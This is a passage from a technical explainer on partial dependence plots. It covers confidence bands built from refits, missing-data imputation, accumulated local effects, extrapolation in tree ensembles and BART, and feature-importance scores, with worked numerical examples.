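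Molnar and colleagues prove that the expected refit curve equals the true curve if the learning method is unbiased, meaning that its predictions are right on average at every combination of features. The proof only swaps the order of two averages. Tree ensembles are unlikely to meet this condition. A leaf covering the top of a real peak also averages in some of the slopes, which lowers the peak, and the shrinkage in boosting and BART pulls predictions towards the middle. This bias is hard to test for, and a band built from refits doesn't include it.

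### An interval from refits

An analyst with one dataset can imitate new samples by drawing random subsets. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15. Each subset contains 63.2 percent of the rows, and the analyst trains a model on it and computes that model's curve from the remaining rows. At each grid value the curves have a mean and a standard deviation s, and with k refits the interval is

mean ± t · s · √(1/k + c)

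where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.14 for a 95 percent interval with 15 refits. Setting c to zero gives the textbook interval for the mean of k independent measurements.

These refits are not independent. Any two subsets share about 63 percent of their rows, and each of the three expensive houses appears in 63 percent of the subsets. If those houses create a bump, most of the refits will have it, so the refits differ less than models fitted to fresh samples would. Adding more refits makes this problem worse, because 1/k shrinks towards zero even though the analyst has collected no data on new houses.

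Molnar and colleagues set c using a correction that Nadeau and Bengio devised in 2003 for estimates of prediction error. Under this correction, c is the number of rows left out divided by the number used for training, here 0.368/0.632, or 0.58. With 15 refits, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

They tested the intervals on two formulas with noise, one linear and one curved with an interaction. For each combination of formula, model and sample size (100 or 1,000 rows), they simulated 10,000 datasets and counted how often a 95 percent interval contained the expected refit curve. These are the percentages for partial dependence, with ranges across the two formulas and sample sizes:

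| Model | Bootstrap, no correction | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsets, no correction | Subsets, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41–43 | 89–90 | 33–36 | 80–84 |
| Random forest | 38–39 | 86–87 | 35–36 | 83–84 |
| Single tree | 54–59 | 96–98 | 47–51 | 91–95 |

When every refit used entirely new data, the uncorrected intervals had 95 percent coverage for all three models. With a single dataset, an uncorrected 95 percent interval for a random forest contained its target less than half the time. The correction restored most of the lost coverage, especially with bootstrap samples, which contain repeated rows.

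The correction falls short for linear models, probably because it assumes too little correlation between refits. If any two refits have a correlation of ρ, the right value of c is ρ/(1 − ρ), so setting c to 0.58 assumes a correlation of 0.37. But for a statistic as simple as the average of one column, the values from two subsets of this size have a correlation of 0.63. At that correlation, the expected coverage is about 32 percent without the correction and 78 percent with it, close to the results for linear models in the table. Single trees are much less stable, so their refits are probably less correlated, and the correction is about right for them.

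Molnar and colleagues also varied the number of refits from 2 to 30. Coverage got worse as the number rose, and the intervals barely narrowed beyond about 20 refits.

All these percentages are for coverage of the expected refit curve, not the true one. A linear model cannot follow the curved formula, yet when every refit used new data, its intervals still contained the average of the fitted lines 95 percent of the time.

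Some models supply a measure of uncertainty from a single fit, but bands based on it can fail in another way, by leaving out the error from averaging over a finite set of rows. In a further simulation with a linear formula and 200 rows, such bands for a correctly specified linear model contained the true curve only 34 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for corrected intervals from refits. Molnar and colleagues attribute the low coverage to this missing error, which BART's usual bands leave out too. But the formula in this test was additive, so the missing error could only shift each curve up or down. The low coverage therefore reflects errors in the curve's height and isn't evidence that the bands were wrong about its shape.

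In the heart-disease example, 15 refits gave a wider band than the single forest did. The steep rise in risk at around 55 remained, but the bump became smoother, and Molnar and colleagues attribute it partly to uncertainty in the fitting. Another reason for caution is that the forest was only slightly more accurate than a logistic regression, with a mean squared error for predicted probabilities of 0.125 against 0.130. A logistic regression with a single term for age can't produce a bump, so the forest can't have gained much accuracy from its bump.

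### When some of the values are missing

Many real tables have missing values, which analysts often fill in before training. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) extended the refit interval to such data. They simulated tables of 1,000 rows, deleted 10, 20 or 40 percent of the values, filled them in by several methods, and checked whether the intervals contained the expected refit curve for complete data.

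Single imputation fills each gap once, for example with the column's average or a random forest's prediction. The models are then refit as if these values had been observed, and the intervals had poor coverage. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and repeats the whole analysis on each completed table. The final variance is the average variance within the tables plus a term for how much the results differ between them, which single imputation omits.

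Multiple imputation came close to 95 percent coverage in most settings, and often did better than the same method on complete data. Golchian and Wright attribute this to multiple imputation overstating the variance while the bootstrap understated it, so that the two errors cancelled. They warn that the errors may not cancel in other data. Coverage could also be worse when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself.

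In another test, 40 percent of the values were deleted from a complete dataset of 1,599 red wines. In the original data, predicted quality rises with alcohol content up to about 12 percent and then levels off. Filling the gaps with averages made the curve too low for strong wines. For most alcohol values, it also made the band narrower than with the complete data, despite the missing values. Multiple imputation gave a curve close to the original and a wider band. This required fitting 600 models instead of 15, because each of the 40 completed tables needed 15 refits.

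### Why pointwise bands cannot judge a shape

Even an interval with perfect coverage at every grid value can mislead a reader about a dip. Suppose that five refits give these heights at two neighbouring grid values:

| | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 | Refit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid value | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Next grid value | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Change | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

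Every refit falls by exactly 1, but a band drawn from the lowest height to the highest hides this. The band is wide because the refits differ in height. It runs from 10 to 14 before the fall and from 9 to 13 after it. Since the two ranges overlap from 10 to 13, a reader would probably conclude that the fall could be noise.

Now reverse the order of the second row, so that refit 1 goes from 10 to 13 and refit 5 goes from 14 to 9. The band looks exactly the same, but the changes are +3, +1, −1, −3 and −5, and two of the five refits rise. No amount of staring at the band can distinguish these cases, because the variance of a change depends on how the two heights vary together:

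Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2·Cov(a, b)

A pointwise band shows the two variances and leaves out the covariance.

The remedy is to compute the change within each refit, then find the mean and interval of those changes. The correction for shared rows still applies, since refits that share a few odd houses may all show the same false dip. Five identical changes would give an interval of zero width, which would understate the uncertainty. If the falls were 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1.5, the formula with c = 0.58 would give an interval from about 0.1 to 1.9. The refits would therefore support a decline, even though the interval for the height at the first grid value would extend 3.9 on either side of 12.

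With BART, the analyst can do the same for each posterior draw without refitting the model. This check would suit the small bend in the curve for stroke in Kapelner and Bleich's car-price model. For each of the 1,000 draws, the analyst would subtract the average of the heights on either side of the bend from the height in the middle. If nearly all of the differences have the same sign, the posterior strongly supports a bend. If a third of them have the opposite sign, the bend could easily be estimation error, and the analyst doesn't need to explain it.

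An analyst who picks the most striking dip in a plot and then tests it has, in effect, tested every dip. A curve with 20 grid values has 19 changes between neighbours. If each test has a 5 percent false positive rate, about one of those changes would appear significant on average even if the true curve were flat.

A simultaneous band solves this problem by making one statement about the whole curve: with 95 percent probability, the curve lies inside the band at every grid value at once. Posterior draws make such a band easy to compute:

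1. At each grid value, find the mean and standard deviation of the draws.
2. For each draw, find the grid value where it is farthest from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and record that distance.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded distances, and draw the band that many standard deviations above and below the mean.

A pointwise band extends about two standard deviations each way. If 20 grid values varied independently, a simultaneous band would need about three. Neighbouring points on a curve usually vary together, so the number needed tends to be lower.

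If a steadily rising line fits inside a valid simultaneous band, the data do not rule out a steadily rising effect. But a simultaneous band for the heights is not very sensitive to changes. In the table above, it would be at least as wide as the pointwise band and would miss the fall. Applying the same three steps to the changes instead of the heights still protects against picking out the most striking dip, and also uses the agreement among the draws.

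Researchers have only recently begun to derive simultaneous bands for random forests. Neumeyer, Rabe and Trabs (2025), in *Asymptotic confidence bands for centered purely random forests*, construct a band that, in large samples, contains the entire true prediction function with at least the chosen probability. They know of no earlier such result for forests. Averaging the band's upper and lower limits over the rows would also give a valid band for the partial dependence curve, because a function that stays between two limits everywhere has an average between the averages of those limits. This band would be wider than necessary because it does not account for errors that cancel between rows. The proof also covers only a simplified forest that always cuts a region in half and chooses the direction without using the data, whereas the random forests used in practice choose their splits from the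 data.

### Wavy curves for features that hardly matter

A bump is more suspect when the whole curve is nearly flat. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, give an example from the design of a hybrid-electric aircraft. Their simulator takes two to five minutes to calculate the fuel consumption of one design, so they trained a fast approximation (a surrogate model) on 300 simulated designs. Its error on 700 other designs was only 1.42 percent.

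Four of the twelve inputs, including the shape of the horizontal tail, each account for under 1 percent of the total importance in predicting fuel consumption. The curves for such inputs sometimes both rise and fall, and Saves and colleagues call these movements "likely surrogate artefacts" that readers should not overinterpret. The curve for the wing's sweep angle, one of the two most influential inputs, also changes direction, falling until about 30 degrees and then rising, but they accept this as a real effect.

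This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a small effect can be real, and an important feature can have a false bump on top of a real slope. Saves and colleagues retrained the surrogate on 100 resampled datasets to get intervals for the importance scores, and they could have used the same 100 models to check whether each rise and fall persisted. They could also have tested the bump directly by running their simulator on 20 designs at five settings of a tail dimension, which would have taken between three and eight hours. Such a direct test is seldom possible with data on patients or houses.

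The example also shows that false bumps can appear without trees or noisy data. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, which makes smooth predictions, and the aircraft simulator has no random noise. But with twelve inputs and only 300 designs to fit, the surrogate's predictions between those designs were still estimates.

### Smoother trees

If the steps themselves are the problem, an analyst can use trees that don't have them. Linero (2022), in *SoftBart*, presents a version of BART in which every row goes both ways at each split, with weights that depend on its distance from the threshold. For a row with feature value x at a split with threshold C, the upper branch gets the weight

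1 / (1 + exp(−(x − C)/τ))

and the lower branch gets the rest. At the threshold, each branch gets half. At a distance τ above it, the upper branch gets 73 percent, and at 2τ it gets 88 percent. The prediction therefore slides from one leaf's value to the other's. As τ approaches zero, the split becomes an ordinary one.

Each tree has its own τ, which the sampler estimates along with the other parameters. Some trees can therefore change gradually and others almost abruptly, so the model can still represent a real threshold. The prior mean of τ is 0.1, on a scale where each numeric feature runs from 0 to 1 according to the rank of its values.

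In one example, chosen to show the effect of smoothness, the data came from a sine curve with a little noise, and ordinary BART's mean squared error was 140 percent larger than SoftBart's. SoftBart also produces partial dependence curves with pointwise bands. On Friedman's 1991 formula, its curve for x₄ followed the true straight line well.

The main drawbacks of soft trees are less flexibility and longer computing time. Linero lists several extensions of BART whose fitting methods do not work with soft trees, including some models for survival times and for noise that varies between rows. Each update also takes more computation, because every row contributes to every leaf. Soft trees remove only the steps in the curve. If five unusual houses pull the curve upwards, SoftBart will draw a smooth bump, which may look more convincing than a jagged one.

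### Monotonicity constraints

Sometimes the analyst knows the direction of an effect. In a model of diamond prices, Linero expects the curve for weight to rise, because a heavier diamond should cost more, all else being equal. Several boosting packages can enforce this direction. For a rising effect, they reject any split that would give the side with higher feature values a lower prediction, and they restrict later splits so they cannot undo the order. If no tree's prediction falls as the feature rises, no individual curve can fall, and neither can their average, the partial dependence curve.

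The constraint removes every dip, whether real or caused by noise. With a constraint on the wing's sweep angle, the aircraft model could not have shown that fuel consumption is lowest at about 30 degrees, which is what a designer most wants to know. The constraint also lets a feature with no effect pick up only upward steps, so random variation that would have looked like a wiggle becomes a gentle rise. Citing that rise as evidence of a positive effect would be circular.

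A constraint is more useful as a test, where the analyst fits the model with and without it and compares the errors on held-out rows. If the constrained model predicts equally well, the dips did not improve prediction, and there is little reason to explain them. If it predicts clearly worse, at least one of the dips probably reflects something real. The test requires fitting only one extra model, far fewer than a set of refits, but it doesn't give an interval for the curve.

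### Correcting the curve with the model's errors

The remaining approach estimates the true curve directly and treats the fitted model as a first draft. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* does this for the effect of an operation. For an ordinary response y, the same idea assigns each row the value

PD_f̂(x_S) + (y − f̂(x)) · p(x_S) / p(x_S | x_C)

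and then fits a smooth curve to these values as a function of the plotted feature. The first term is the usual partial dependence. The second is the model's error for that row, multiplied by a weight that compares how common the feature's value is overall with how common it is among rows with the same complement features. If the model's curve has a false bump at age 50, its predictions for people of that age will be too high on average, and their negative errors will pull the curve back down. The model must not have seen these rows in training, or its errors would be too small, so the analyst trains it on one part of the data and computes the errors on another.

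The weights are needed because partial dependence averages over everyone's complement features, while 50-year-olds have their own mix of them. Giving more weight to 50-year-olds whose complement features are unusual for their age makes the group resemble the whole population.

The corrected curve converges to the true one if either the prediction model or the model for the weights is right, and it has pointwise and simultaneous confidence bands. But the analyst has to estimate a conditional density, the distribution of the plotted feature for every combination of the other features, which can be harder than predicting the response. The weights can also become very large. If 10 percent of all rows have a certain value but only 1 percent of rows with similar other features do, an error in one of those rows is multiplied by ten.

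Fitting the smooth curve introduces a bias of its own. With a smoothing window of width h, the estimate is centred on approximately

true curve + (constant) · h² · (second derivative of the true curve)

Smoothing lowers the curve's peaks, where the second derivative is negative, and fills in its dips. The usual band is therefore a band for a flattened version of the curve. An analyst can estimate this bias and subtract it, but second derivatives are hard to estimate, and in the surgery study's simulations the subtraction increased the curve's typical error. The error of the partial dependence estimates also grew as the features became more correlated. With 1,000 rows, an additive model had a smaller error, although the simulated effect was additive, which favored that model.

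With about 114,000 patients in the real data, subtracting the bias made little difference to the curves for age. The benefit of keyhole surgery was greatest for patients aged 60 to 70 and partly declined at older ages. The conditional average, the additive model and the partial dependence curve all had this shape, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one method, but it could still be peculiar to these patients.

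## Predictions where there are no data

The four-row dataset used earlier contains the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and computing its partial dependence curve takes sixteen predictions. Ten of these are for pairs that do not appear in the dataset. They did no harm in that example because the formula x₁ + 2x₂ was assumed to hold everywhere.

A fitted model is not guaranteed to follow the formula where there are no data. Suppose a model follows it everywhere except at the pair (0, 2), where it predicts 100 instead of 4. The partial dependence at x₁ = 0 is now the average of 0, 2, 2 and 100, so it rises from 2 to 26, and the curve becomes 26, 3, 4, 5. For the only row with x₁ = 0, changing x₁ to 1 raises the prediction by 1, but a reader of the curve would think that predictions fall sharply.

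The model's predictions for the four actual rows are the same as before. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the fault either, because those rows come from the same source and also lack the pair (0, 2). Predicting at such a combination, with little or no training data nearby, is called extrapolation.

Analysts use held-out accuracy to support their partial dependence plots. Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, fitted boosted trees to about 3.4 million yearly wage records from Portugal. Their model explained about half the variation in wages at firms left out of the training, compared with about 40 percent for the best linear regressions, and they treat this as a credibility check on their plots. The check does guard against overfitting, but the held-out data have the same gaps as the training data. If hardly any very large firms have middling productivity and capital, the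 check barely tests predictions for such firms. The plots rely heavily on these predictions because Bakirov and colleagues hold the other features at their medians or most common categories.

The value of 26 correctly describes the model, and anyone who plans to feed the model pairs like (0, 2) needs to know about it. However, it provides no evidence about the process that produced the data.

### How different models fill the gaps

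A tree assigns every possible combination of values to some leaf, whether or not the combination occurs. With correlated features, the choice of leaf can be arbitrary. Suppose the four rows have responses of 0, 3, 4 and 7, exactly as the formula predicts, and a tree keeps splitting until each row has its own leaf. At the first two splits, cutting on x₁ and cutting on x₂ reduce the error equally, so the greedy search has no reason to prefer either. Only x₁ can separate the two middle rows. One possible tree uses x₁ throughout, and another uses x₂ for the first two splits. Both fit all four rows perfectly, but they have very different partial dependence curves for x₁:

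| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tree that uses x₁ throughout | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Tree that uses x₂ where it can | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The curve should rise by 3. It rises by 7 for one tree and by 0.5 for the other.

A single tree or a random forest predicts averages of observed responses, so its predictions can't leave their range. Neither could predict 100 from these data. But predictions can still differ widely within that range. At (0, 2), the two trees predict 0 and 7, the lowest and highest responses in the table. Boosted trees and BART add their trees' outputs, so at an unseen combination they can also go beyond the observed range.

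Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examined how random forests predict where there are no data. They simulated 200 rows with two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of about 0.9. The response was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the forests' predictions. Near the data, the predictions depended on x₁, as they should, but in the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they also depended on x₂.

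The reason is similar to the one in the four-row example. In the corner where x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 0.9, the right prediction is 0.1. A leaf that covers this corner must get its training rows either from those where both features are low or from those where both are high. If 70 percent of the trees use the low rows and predict about 0.1, and the rest use the high rows and predict about 0.9, the forest predicts about 0.34. Errors like this make x₂ look more influential than it is. The individual curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where the data supported them but could depart from it a lot elsewhere.

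In the same experiment, the forests erred in a consistent direction, while the neural networks, each with 20 hidden units, mainly varied from one refit to the next. This variation grew with distance from the data. An analyst who fits only one network sees a single smooth curve and can't tell from it whether another network would have given the same one.

### BART away from the data

Chipman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that BART's intervals widen far from the data, which would give readers a warning. How well this works depends on what "far" means.

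BART's intervals stop widening once a feature goes beyond its observed range, because BART places its thresholds within that range and every posterior draw is flat beyond its last threshold. If x₁ runs from 0 to 3 in the data, the band is equally wide at x₁ = 10 and x₁ = 1,000. Wang, He and Hahn reported that standard versions of BART give inaccurate predictions and overly narrow intervals outside the range of the training data, and they attached Gaussian processes to BART's leaves to address this.

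Partial dependence plots rarely extrapolate beyond the observed range, because their grids normally stay within it. Their problem is with combinations such as (0, 2), where each value is common enough but the pair never occurs. The claim is more plausible for these combinations. Some draws may resemble the tree that relies on x₁ and others the tree that relies on x₂, and their predictions at (0, 2) would then differ by up to 7. The band would be wide because the data don't determine the prediction there.

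But the band reflects only the possibilities that BART's prior makes reasonably probable. If the true response at (0, 2) were 100, the data would contain no sign of it, and the default prior would give it almost no probability. With responses from 0 to 7, the prior for any prediction is centred on 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.75, which puts 100 about 55 standard deviations away. The prior also favours shallow trees, so BART tends to fill gaps by adding up effects estimated elsewhere. This works well if the true function is additive, but if there is an interaction in the gap, the band may be narrow and in the wrong place. A wide band is therefore a useful warning, but a narrow one is weak evidence that the data support the curve.

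### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and Mentch also ran a larger simulation, with ten features between 0 and 1 and the response

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

All the features were independent except x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. The curves were averages over 50 datasets of 2,000 rows each. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so any distortion would be easy to see.

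Correlation between features did not obviously worsen the forests' partial dependence curves for x₁. A forest's curve is usually too flat near the ends of a feature's range, because the leaves there also average in rows from farther inside. With a correlation of 0.9, the curve for x₁ seemed to flatten less. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the correlated pair has a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on those two features more often. This brings the curve for x₁ closer to the truth, but x₁ would then look stronger than x₃, which has the same coefficient and keeps its flattened curve. For the neural networks, correlation made the partial dependence curves more variable, and many individual curves were far from the true line.

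Linear regressions had neither problem. Hooker and Mentch prove that the partial dependence curve of a linear model fitted by least squares is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, and that every individual curve has the same slope. Correlation between features does not affect this result, because the same formula applies in the corners without data. In their simulation, the model's extrapolation into those corners was also correct, because the true relationship was linear.

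A linear model with interaction terms is much less safe. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted three models to the Boston housing data, where the average home value is about $22,500. A linear regression with pairwise interactions predicted best on held-out rows, with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest, but it extrapolated worst. For one row with a home value of $8,800, it predicted $6,000. Calculating SHAP values also requires predictions for invented rows, and some of those predictions were around −$1 million. The random forest was hardly affected, even though it was the least accurate on held-out rows.

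### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), a curve that stays close to the data. Partial dependence moves every row across the feature's whole range, while ALE moves each row only a short distance from its actual value. It records how much the prediction changes, then adds up the average changes across the range.

For a smooth model, the definition is

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_S | X_S = z] dz − constant

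where the integral runs from the bottom of the feature's range up to x. The derivative ∂f/∂x_S is the slope of the prediction in the plotted feature. At each value z, ALE averages this slope over cases that actually have a value of z, and then adds up the averages. A tree's slope is zero except at its jumps, where it is undefined, so in practice the calculation uses differences:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. Apley and Zhu use quantiles, so that each interval has about the same number of rows.
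2. For every row in an interval, predict twice, with the plotted feature set to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, leaving the complement features alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the finished curve so that it averages zero over the data.

As a formula, with n_k rows in interval k, the curve at the upper edge of interval m is

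ALE(z_m) = Σ_{k=1…m} (1/n_k) · Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, x_iC) − f(z_{k−1}, x_iC)] − constant

In the altered four-row example, the edges can be 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the lowest value included in the first interval:

| Interval | Rows | Changes in prediction | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1 − 0 and 3 − 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | (2, 1) | 4 − 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | (3, 2) | 7 − 6 | 1 | 3 |

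The curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, which is the coefficient of x₁. The model's prediction of 100 at (0, 2) doesn't affect the curve, because ALE never evaluates the model there. The only row with x₂ = 2 has x₁ = 3, and ALE lowers x₁ in that row no further than 2.

Like the conditional average, ALE averages over rows with similar values of the plotted feature. But it does not pick up the effect of x₂ in the same way, because each difference compares two predictions with the same x₂, so the term 2x₂ cancels. For any additive model, ALE recovers each feature's contribution exactly, apart from a constant, however strongly the features are correlated.

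Apley and Zhu simulated 200 rows in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the response was x₁ + x₂². They fitted a tree with 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation. Its partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the response in the empty corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high. Its ALE curves were close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

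They then added noise and fitted a neural network to each of 50 new datasets. In cross-validation the networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance, close to the roughly 97.2 percent that the true function could explain. Many of their partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves were close to the truth in every dataset. The problem in the altered example can therefore also occur with fitted models whose predictions no one has changed.

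ALE also needs less computation than partial dependence. It takes two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence takes one per row for every grid point. For a boosted model of 6,000 trees fitted to census data on 30,162 people, an ALE curve with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 points took about 9 minutes. The two kinds of curve were nearly identical for the features plotted, so extrapolation can be harmless in real data.

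### Objections to ALE

ALE still uses predictions for invented rows, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) in the table above. If the faulty prediction of 100 were at (2, 2), the last difference would be 7 − 100, and the ALE curve would run 0, 1, 2, −91. Partial dependence would be wrong only at x₁ = 2, where it would be 27.5 instead of 4. Borgonovo and colleagues list ALE among the methods affected by extrapolation, though they add that its invented rows always lie close to real ones.

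Narrower intervals shorten the steps but leave fewer rows in each interval, which makes the averages noisier. An error in one interval shifts all of the curve to its right relative to the part on its left. An analyst with four rows has little choice of width, but one with thousands can try several widths and see whether the curve changes.

A yes-or-no feature has only one step, so ALE cannot use narrower intervals. It sets every row to "no" and to "yes" and averages the differences, exactly as partial dependence does. *Partial Dependence through Stratification* uses 2,000 simulated people to show what can go wrong. In the formula for their weight, each inch of height adds 10 pounds and pregnancy adds 40. Half of the people are women, and half of the women are pregnant. A random forest fitted these data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 on rows left out of each tree's training. Partial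 dependence and ALE both put the effect of pregnancy at 30 pounds, because both used the forest's predictions for pregnant men. If the forest added the correct 40 pounds for women, it must have added about 20 for men on average.

ALE did better than partial dependence for height, which has many values. The partial dependence curve had a kink at 70 inches, the height of the tallest women. Above that height, the calculation used predictions for pregnant women taller than any in the data, and the forest predicted lower weights for some of them as their height increased. *Partial Dependence through Stratification* found that the ALE curve was straight, as it should be.

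Interactions raise a more basic objection. Take f = x₁x₂ again, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz among cases with x₁ = z. Adding up these slopes gives

ALE(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1)

(The 2016 version of the paper by Apley and Zhu omits the ½.) ALE gives a U where partial dependence gave a flat line, even though every individual curve is straight. The left side of the U comes from rows with low x₂ and the right side from rows with high x₂, so the curve does not show what would happen to a given row as x₁ went from −2 to 2.

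Apley and Zhu reply that the U-shaped curve is right about small changes. If ρ is 0.9, rows with x₁ near −1 have an average x₂ of about −0.9, so a small increase in x₁ lowers their predictions on average. The two ALE curves also summarise the predictions well, since their sum accounts for about 98 percent of the variance at this ρ. An ALE curve is therefore reliable for comparing neighbouring values of a feature, but it is reliable for distant values only if the feature doesn't interact with others that change as it does.

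ALE also can't correct a model that attributes an effect to the wrong feature. For the two trees that fit the four rows perfectly, the ALE curves for x₁ rise by 7 and by 1, so they differ almost as much as the partial dependence curves do. Zhu and Apley (2025) accept this limit in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They hold that an interpretation method can only be expected to interpret the function it is given, and that a poor function is a separate problem.

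### Importance scores

Extrapolation also affects scores that rank features by importance, and the evidence about these scores is often cited against partial dependence plots. The usual score, permutation importance, is the increase in the model's error when one column is shuffled. Shuffling a column, like overwriting it, creates unlikely combinations of feature values. But the score summarises prediction errors, so a distorted ranking does not show which way a partial dependence curve bends.

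In the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch found that forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked the features correctly when x₁ and x₂ were independent. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficients, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient.

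More data did not always remove the error. In a variation where x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of only 0.8, the error disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak, but the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 rows when it was strong.

Hooker and Mentch recommend scores that avoid extrapolation, for example by shuffling a column and then retraining the model. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked among the more important features by the usual score, but among the less important after retraining. Such scores tend instead to understate the importance of features that carry nearly the same information, because the model can do without any one of them. Zhu and Apley consider this as worrying as extrapolation. Their alternative accumulates small changes in the prediction along many separate paths through the data, without averaging them first, and uses the variance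 of the resulting curves as the score. It agreed with permutation importance when the model extrapolated well, and was more reliable when the model extrapolated poorly.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from ALE's short steps, one averaging the squared changes in prediction across the intervals and the other averaging the squared slopes. On the ten-feature formula with a correlation of 0.9, the score based on changes gave values and rankings far from their benchmark, and they conclude that extrapolation still affects it. This score also depends heavily on the grid. For a straight line with a slope of 1 from 0 to 1, it equals 0.005 with ten equal intervals and a quarter of that with twenty.

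The slope-based score gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅. This matches the coefficients but not the benchmark, which measures only the information that a feature does not share with the others. The benchmark score is 0.033 for x₁ and 0.176 for x₃. Better extrapolation would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what importance should mean.

### Marking, approximating and stratifying

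The simplest remedy is to show readers where the data are. Hooker and Mentch draw each individual curve as a solid line over the values of the plotted feature that are plausible for that row, and as a broken line elsewhere. If the curves bend only where the lines are broken, the bend is an extrapolation. The hard part is deciding which values are plausible. In their simulation, Hooker and Mentch knew the distribution of the features, so they could set the plausible range at two standard deviations either way. With real data, an analyst has to estimate how the plotted feature depends on all the others.

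It is better to mark regions without data on the plot than to remove them. Averaging only the parts of the curves supported by data gives the conditional average, which mixes in the effects of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch warn that this trimming could be strongly misleading.

Another remedy replaces the model with a simpler function that matches it where there are data. Hooker proposed in 2007 to find the functions g and h that minimise

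∫ (f(x) − g(x_S) − h(x_C))² · p(x) dx

and to plot g. Because p(x) is the joint distribution of all the features, the fit pays no attention to combinations that never occur. In the altered example, p is zero at (0, 2), so the value of 100 doesn't count. If g and h are straight lines, the four rows determine them fully, with slopes of 1 and 2. If they can have any shape, the rows do not determine them, because a function of x₁ alone could produce 0, 3, 4 and 7. The data can't separate the two features without some assumption about shape, and this method makes the analyst state one.

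Estimating p is hard with many features, and Apley and Zhu object that the method must also solve for all its component functions at once. A common shortcut is to fit an additive model, with one smooth curve per feature, to the ensemble's predictions for the actual data rows. Hooker and Mentch favour this for plots. For importance scores, Zhu and Apley prefer to avoid such substitute models because the results depend on how the analyst fits them. An additive approximation also turns interactions into single-feature curves, such as the U shapes for x₁x₂, so it should be read with the same caution as ALE.

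The method in *Partial Dependence through Stratification* does not use the black-box model. It grows a tree that predicts the response from every feature except the plotted one, so that each leaf collects rows that are alike in those features. Within a leaf, it sorts the rows by the plotted feature and computes the slope of the actual responses from one value to the next. It then averages the slopes from all the leaves that cover a given value and adds up the averages as ALE does.

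In the four-row example, only (1, 1) and (2, 1) have the same x₂. Their responses are 3 and 4, so the curve has a slope of 1 between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2. The method draws no curve elsewhere because the four rows can't support one. For categorical variables, it compares average responses within each leaf. In the body-weight example, it attributed the full 40 pounds to pregnancy because it compared pregnant women only with similar people in the data.

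The method depends on good matches. If the leaves are large, the rows in them also differ in other features, and those differences affect the curve. If the leaves are small, the plotted feature may not vary within them, and the method has to discard those rows. When two features are nearly identical, matching on one also fixes the other, and both curves can come out flat. Noise is also a bigger problem without a model to smooth the responses. Because the method doesn't use a model, it can't reveal that a particular model predicts 100 at (0, 2).

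### Rebuilding the predictions

Comparing the sum of the curves with the model's predictions reveals the fault that held-out accuracy did not. If a set of curves describes a model well, their sum should be close to the model's predictions for real rows. In the altered example, adding the centred partial dependence curves for x₁ and x₂ to the mean prediction gives 12, −9, −8 and 19. The model predicts 0, 3, 4 and 7, so every row is off by 12. The ALE curves reproduce all four predictions exactly.

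In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer used this approach to compare partial dependence, ALE, and curves made from SHAP values and from LIME, which fits a simple model around each row. They used 9 synthetic designs as well as their 13 real datasets, and fitted neural networks and support vector machines in addition to the two kinds of tree ensemble.

By their proof for independent features, the partial dependence curves are already the best additive summary, so stretching or shrinking them can't improve the match. With correlated features it can, so Selbæk and Hammer scored the curves both as drawn and after giving each one its own best-fitting multiplier. These are the average R² values on the real datasets, measured against the models' predictions for held-out rows:

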